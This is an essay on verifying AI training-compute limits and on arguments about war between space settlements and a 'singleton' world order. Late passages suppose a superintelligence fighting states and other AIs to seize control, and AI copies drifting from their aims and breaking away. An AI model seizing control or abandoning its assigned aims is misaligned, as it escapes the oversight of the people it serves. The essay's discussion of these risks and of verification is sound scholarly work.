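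The American administration rejects slowing down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same week in which Trump says he and Xi both want regulations. He may have meant rules that each country makes for itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

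### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Even governments that wanted such a treaty would need a way to verify compliance. Most proposals limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, because training the best AI takes vast numbers of specialised chips. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for about 29 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or electricity metering.

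Smaller runs are much easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. A thousand H100 chips could do that many in a month using 1.4 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The draft would therefore require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach the limit.

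The main gap in this plan is undeclared chips. Companies have already sold a great many chips, and smugglers have moved some across borders. Random checks of records from declared chips can be very effective. If one record in a hundred shows illegal training, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But these checks can't find undeclared chips. The limit on calculations would also need revising. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability each year, a training run of the size allowed today will achieve in three years what now takes eight times as many calculations.

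*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a case with a second processor, which would monitor how the owner uses the chip and could block uses that break the rules. The design would be public so that both sides could check it for hidden functions. But a state trying to cheat would have the chip in its own building, with as much time and equipment as it could provide to break the seal, and engineers have yet to show that any case can withstand that. Chips already in use would also lack this hardware.

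*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitors attached to the chips, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. A cheat with an even chance of getting past each of six independent methods would get past all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But Baker and colleagues say that much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced a determined attacker. A separate monitor would also have to tell training from ordinary use without revealing the model. That is getting harder, since many models now learn by attempting millions of problems, and most of that work looks just like answering customers.

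### What missile inspectors could see

Inspections worked, for example, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, with inspectors from each country watching the other.

The treaty worked well for sharing information and checking compliance. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other sent inspectors to confirm the list and then made further visits at short notice. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, 1,846 to 846, but as a kind of compensation it got rid of American missiles in Europe that could have reached its territory within minutes. If one side cheated, the other could punish it by leaving the treaty and rebuilding.

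Missiles are easier to inspect than AI training. They are large and have no civilian use, and since the treaty allowed none at all, finding even one would have proved a breach. AI chips are harder to judge because the same chip can be switched from running a hospital's records to a forbidden training run.

But the missile inspectors had a similar problem at a factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's. American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate, if necessary with X-ray images, without needing to see the designs. A handful of factories make nearly all the world's most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips in much the same way, although they would still have to find the ones already sold.

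The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was meant to ban certain missiles permanently, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Neither country could still send inspectors to settle the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

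## Descendants of humanity spread across space

American inspectors could live beside the missile factory at Votkinsk because it was only a flight away. If people settle other planets, and later the planets of other stars, their descendants may be months or decades of travel apart, with no easy way to check on each other. The philosopher Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that they would find it extremely difficult to avoid war, and published a shorter version of the argument that year in the magazine *Nautilus*.

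### Why distant neighbours might strike first

Torres's argument has six steps:

1. Settlers in different places would become different species. Natural selection would change them slowly, and they would alter their own bodies and brains much faster. Their languages, religions and politics would diverge too.
2. They would struggle to understand each other's intentions. Some might doubt that the others were conscious, and so see no reason to spare them.
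3. Without trust, each would suspect that its neighbours' defences were preparations to attack, and the security dilemma would drive them all to arm.
4. States keep the peace among their own citizens, but a government spanning many stars could not, because its police would arrive decades late.
5. Deterrence would fail as well. The victim of an attack would have too many suspects to know whom to punish, and new weapons have often appeared before the defences against them.
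6. Each civilisation would therefore have a reason to destroy its neighbours first, even if it wished them no harm.

Torres concludes that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely, and that the longer people wait to do it, the better. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Danaher agrees that nobody could rule out such a war but doubts that Torres has shown it to be likely. He asks why two groups 200 light-years apart would care what the other was doing if they had nothing to compete for. Torres would answer with the sixth step, in which the attacker wants safety rather than resources.

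### Earth as one island among many

Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who is more concerned with our own solar system. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, compares a settled solar system to an archipelago in which Earth is one island, and not the best placed. Several intelligent species with advanced technology would live there without a common government. He thinks the machines they would need just to live and travel in space could do far more damage than nuclear weapons.

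Deudney's main example is asteroids. According to the publisher's summary of his *Dark Skies* (2020), settlers would need to move them, and anyone who can move an asteroid can aim it at a planet. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* objects that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker might have to start pushing one decades in advance, a small error would make it miss, and astronomers watching for natural impacts would probably notice the change of course. Nuclear weapons are easier to aim and hide. This is a good reason to worry less about asteroids, but settlers could have nuclear weapons too.

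Deudney also expects biological weapons to become more tempting. Today, a plague designed to kill an entire enemy population could also kill the attacker's own people, but it might not if the enemy were another species. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of Deudney's book, denies that this danger is new, citing what smallpox did in the Americas. It argues that progress in defences will matter more than how far the species have diverged. Most diseases also infect more than one species, so an attacker closely related to its enemy would still risk infecting its own people, though uploaded minds would not face this risk because they have no bodies to infect.

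### What distance does to warning, negotiation and retaliation

Distance slows attackers as well as police. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, the futurist says a missile fired at Mars would take a few months to arrive, giving its targets time to move. A space station that changed its speed by one metre per second would be about 16,000 kilometres from its expected position after six months. However, a guided missile could follow the station, and a city on the ground could not move. Earth orbit is much more dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast.

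Compare a settlement on Mars with one at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, 4.24 light-years away. Suppose that a weapon takes six months to reach Mars, that one aimed at Proxima Centauri travels at a quarter of the speed of light (the speed Torres uses for spaceships), and that the defenders can see the launch and respond immediately.

| | Earth and Mars | Earth and Proxima Centauri |
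|---|---|---|
| Signal, one way | 3 to 22 minutes | 4.24 years |
| Question and answer | 6 to 45 minutes | 8.5 years |
| Weapon's journey | 6 months | 17 years |
| Warning once the defenders see the launch | Almost 6 months | 12.7 years |
| Earliest counterattack, counted from the launch | About 6 months | 21.2 years |

In a conflict between Earth and Mars, the defenders would have months to find out whether an apparent launch was an attack, an accident or an instrument error, much longer than American officials had when they almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The two sides could also exchange thousands of messages before the weapon arrived.

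Between Earth and Proxima Centauri, the two sides would have time for only one exchange. The defenders' protest would reach the attackers 8.5 years after the launch. If the attackers relented at once, their order to turn back would reach the weapon in year 11, about two thirds of the way to its target. If they refused, the defenders' second protest would reach the attackers just as the weapon hit.

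Retaliation would also come late. A government that values next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's would count a loss 21 years away at only a third of its size. Posthumans who expected to live for millennia, and discounted future losses by only 0.1 percent a year, would count almost all of it. Long lives would strengthen deterrence but would also make preventive war more tempting.

A civilisation planning to attack would see its neighbour as it was 4.24 years earlier, and its weapon would take another 17 years to arrive. If the neighbour's strength doubled every ten years, it would be more than four times as strong when the weapon arrived as it had looked when the attackers decided to strike.

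These advantages for the defender depend on slow weapons. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a weapon would arrive about 16 days after the defenders saw the launch. Sandberg is unsure how the balance would change as technology improved. Better ships might make it easier to attack other solar systems, but wars across a whole galaxy might take too long to be practical. On the largest scales, he expects peace, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies apart so fast that even a message from one would never reach another.

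Ćirković makes a related objection in his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that Torres treats every kind of settlement alike. He says that communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system hardly matter, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, only delays of thousands or millions of years would have at least some of the effects Torres describes.

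The comparison with empires holds only if people live very long lives. A governor who lived to 80 and waited two months for a reply from the capital would spend 1/480 of a lifetime on one exchange. A governor at Proxima Centauri would have to live about 4,000 years for one exchange to take the same share of a lifetime. Ćirković is right that a common government is much more feasible within the solar system than between stars, but attacks within the solar system would also arrive much sooner.

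### When striking first would pay

Torres's sixth step depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose a civilisation would lose 100 if its neighbour destroyed it and 5 by launching an attack itself, and believes that the neighbour will attack with probability *q*. An attack by either side succeeds with probability *s*, and a neighbour that survives one always strikes back. The civilisation's expected loss is 100*qs* if it waits and 100*s*(1 − *s*) + 5 if it strikes first.

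| Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss from striking first | Expected loss from waiting, if the neighbour is certain to attack | Striking first is better if the chance of being attacked is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 90 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | Never |

If attacks usually succeed, a fairly small suspicion is enough to start a war. If they usually fail, even a civilisation that is certain its neighbour will attack does better to wait and rely on its defences. Having too many suspects, as Torres points out, also makes striking first more attractive. If attacks succeed half the time but a survivor can identify the attacker only one time in five, striking first is the better choice once the chance of being attacked is above 33 percent, rather than 60 percent.

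Ćirković expects most attacks to fail. Unless one side was far more advanced, the defenders of a solar system would have an overwhelming advantage in supplies, local knowledge and ability to concentrate forces. They could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Plunder would make little sense anyway, because even if settlers had claimed 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions would still be undefended. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs would need far fewer resources to broadcast them than to send an army.

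Much of this is persuasive about conquest but less so about destruction. An attacker who only wants to destroy a dangerous neighbour does not care if the neighbour burns its own factories, and does not need supplies for an occupation.

### Galaxy-destroying weapons and smaller ones

Torres also warns of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. Including dark matter would raise that roughly tenfold. He knows of no process that could release so much energy, and says the destruction would in any case take tens or hundreds of millions of years, giving the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

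The slowness of such a war is a better objection than the energy it would need, because it is hard to see why anyone would start a war that took so long. Sandberg describes a way to extract up to 40 percent of the energy in matter by letting it spiral into a rapidly spinning black hole. At 40 percent, a little over 8,000 stars like the Sun would supply enough energy, out of the 100 billion or more in the galaxy.

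Neighbours would have reason to fear much smaller weapons. A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a quarter of the speed of light has about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules of kinetic energy, equal to about 700,000 megatons of TNT. That is more than a hundred times the combined yield of all the nuclear weapons in the world. Anyone who could send settlers to another star at that speed could devastate a planet by crashing the ship into it.

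Weapons that destroy one world at a time would leave survivors, though, which weakens the claim that settling space makes extinction more likely. Suppose any two worlds have a 1 in 1,000 chance of fighting each other in a given century, and that each war destroys both. With only two worlds, war is unlikely but would kill everyone. With 100 worlds, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so about five wars would occur in the first century, leaving about 90 worlds. Torres also worries about suffering, and five such wars would cause an enormous amount of it.

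A weapon that spread by itself could be an exception. Torres mentions speculation that a particle accelerator could cause space to collapse into a more stable state, starting a bubble of destruction growing at the speed of light. Ćirković replies that nobody knows whether space is unstable in this way. Sandberg says that even this would be a local disaster, because the most distant galaxies are moving away too fast for the bubble to reach them.

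### Whether aggression would survive

Ćirković also argues that Torres has given posthumans the motives of biological animals. He traces aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives to natural selection, and expects beings that no longer evolve this way to lose these traits. His example is the society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who can easily copy themselves and send the copies to other galaxies. They have no genes to pass on and face no real threats from their environment, so he sees nothing that would favour aggression. He thinks postbiological civilisations would probably be much more peaceful than biological ones. He accepts that goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but says Torres must show that they are the main cause of war.

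Fearon's model goes some way towards meeting that demand, because even two perfectly calm civilisations could fight over a commitment problem.

Selection could also continue without genes. It requires only that copies inherit aims, that the aims differ, and that some aims lead to more surviving copies than others. Suppose 1 percent of settlements want to expand quickly and double in number every century, while the rest double every two centuries. After 2,000 years, the fast expanders would make up about 91 percent of all settlements.

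Ćirković himself makes a similar argument when he says that not every possible kind of mind would flourish. He imagines one AI that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants only to make spaceships. He says that if they started with equal resources, the spaceship maker would easily win any realistic conflict and could then fill the universe with its values. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that postbiological civilisations would be peaceful, because in his example competition determines which aims survive. It also fits badly with his view that defenders have an overwhelming advantage.

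Expanding quickly is not the same as being aggressive, however. While unclaimed stars are plentiful, settlers who hurry to reach them will do better than those who stop to fight. Aggression would become more useful once nearly every star had an owner, since further growth would then mean taking someone else's. Posthumans could prevent this kind of selection by copying their aims exactly in every generation, because selection acts only on differences. But that would remove much of the diversity that Ćirković wants to protect.

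### Diversity on Earth and in space

Ćirković believes Torres's reasoning would justify repression on Earth. Genetic enhancement, brain implants and uploading could produce very different minds without anyone leaving the planet, and hostile groups could reach each other much more easily here than across space. If such differences inevitably lead to war, governments should suppress them, by force if necessary. He finds this conclusion repugnant and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity.

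Torres could answer that people on Earth need a government to restrain their violence but not to reduce their differences. Bostrom argued, when discussing enhancement, that peaceful societies already include very unequal people. That answer is reasonable, but it applies equally to Mars, where orders from Earth would arrive within 22 minutes. Torres therefore has a much stronger case against settling other stars than against settling the solar system.

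Ćirković adds that staying on Earth would not make humanity safe if intelligent aliens exist. If Torres is right that civilisations in space tend to attack each other, aliens could one day attack Earth anyway. Torres assumes that no other species can colonise space, but nobody knows whether that is true.

A comment on Torres's LessWrong post *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?* (philosophytorres, 2017) suggests that diversity might even favour peace. Torres had written that some species might use weapons that others could not understand. The commenter replies that a civilisation made up of many kinds of mind would have a wider range of technologies than a uniform one, and more practice at living with strangers. That could make it stronger and less likely to attack a neighbour merely for being different.

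### A singleton as the cure

Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI. If it controlled every settlement, it could punish any that attacked another, which would remove the reason to strike first.

In *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, Torres (2019) argues that only a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence could work. The argument is about Earth, where new technologies are giving small groups the power to do enormous damage. Torres thinks states are losing the ability to enforce their laws, so even mass surveillance by ordinary governments would not be enough.

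In space, even a superintelligence would face the delays that Torres thinks would defeat any common government. It might avoid them by sending a copy of itself with every group of settlers to enforce the same laws without waiting for instructions. But the copies would have to stay loyal. If there were 10,000 worlds, and each copy had a 0.1 percent chance of changing its aims in any thousand years, about ten worlds would break away in that time. The nearest loyal world might be years away, and it would have trouble forcing a rebel to obey if Ćirković is right about the defender's advantage.

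Within the solar system, a singleton might not need superintelligence. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes a federation of planets and colonies that would each run their own local affairs. The American states formed a federal government when a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks, and a signal from Earth reaches Pluto in about five hours. Crawford acknowledges that the American federation did not prevent a civil war, but he thinks the states would have fought more wars without it. He also notes that the American colonists shared a sense of identity before they united, which posthuman species might lack.

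### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

A singleton, meaning a single body strong enough to stop every war, could also stop every attempt to replace it. Sandberg thinks a singleton might be worth having if it kept humanity from destroying itself, but he warns that one with even slightly bad values could deprive us of most of the future. Ćirković suggests that all realistic singletons may be morally repugnant.

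Suppose any government has a 20 percent chance of ending up with terrible values. Among ten independent civilisations, about two will probably end up with such values, but the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. With a singleton, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will live under terrible values. The expected share of people living under terrible values is the same in both cases, but the independent civilisations almost certainly preserve something good, provided the bad ones do not conquer or destroy the rest.

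Deudney fears that expansion could lead to tyranny even without a singleton. He expects Earth to unite against the threat from other worlds, under a government with massive weapons in space and extensive power over its people. The Space Review replies that outside threats do not reliably produce totalitarian states, since North and South Korea faced similar circumstances and developed opposite kinds of government. Crawford accepts the danger but thinks that bringing every colony into a federation from the start would remove the threat that causes it.

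### The struggle to found a singleton

Trying to create a singleton could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Another comment on Torres's LessWrong post points out that a superintelligence might have to fight nuclear-armed states and other AI systems to take control, and that if it broke down, the failure would be permanent. Torres agreed, and replied that this makes it even more important to learn how to build a safe superintelligence. But a state might fight to stop even a safe singleton if a rival controlled it, as the proposal for deterrence by sabotage assumes.

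States were traditionally founded when one group became strong enough to subdue the others. Deudney argues that this may no longer work, because the losing side may now be able to destroy the winner. He prefers binding mutual restraints, such as arms control, which would not put all the weapons in one government's hands.

How much risk is worth taking to found a singleton by force depends on how dangerous it is to leave civilisations independent. Suppose founding one has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophic war, while independence has a 1 percent chance of causing one each century. The cumulative risk from independence would take about 36 centuries to reach 30 percent. Over a million years, a singleton that prevented all later wars would be much safer, but there would be no reason to rush into founding one by force.

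Crawford's federation would avoid a war of conquest if colonies joined while they were still small. A few thousand people on Mars who depended on supplies from Earth would have good reason to join on fair terms. Once they could feed and defend themselves, Earth would have to persuade them to stay.
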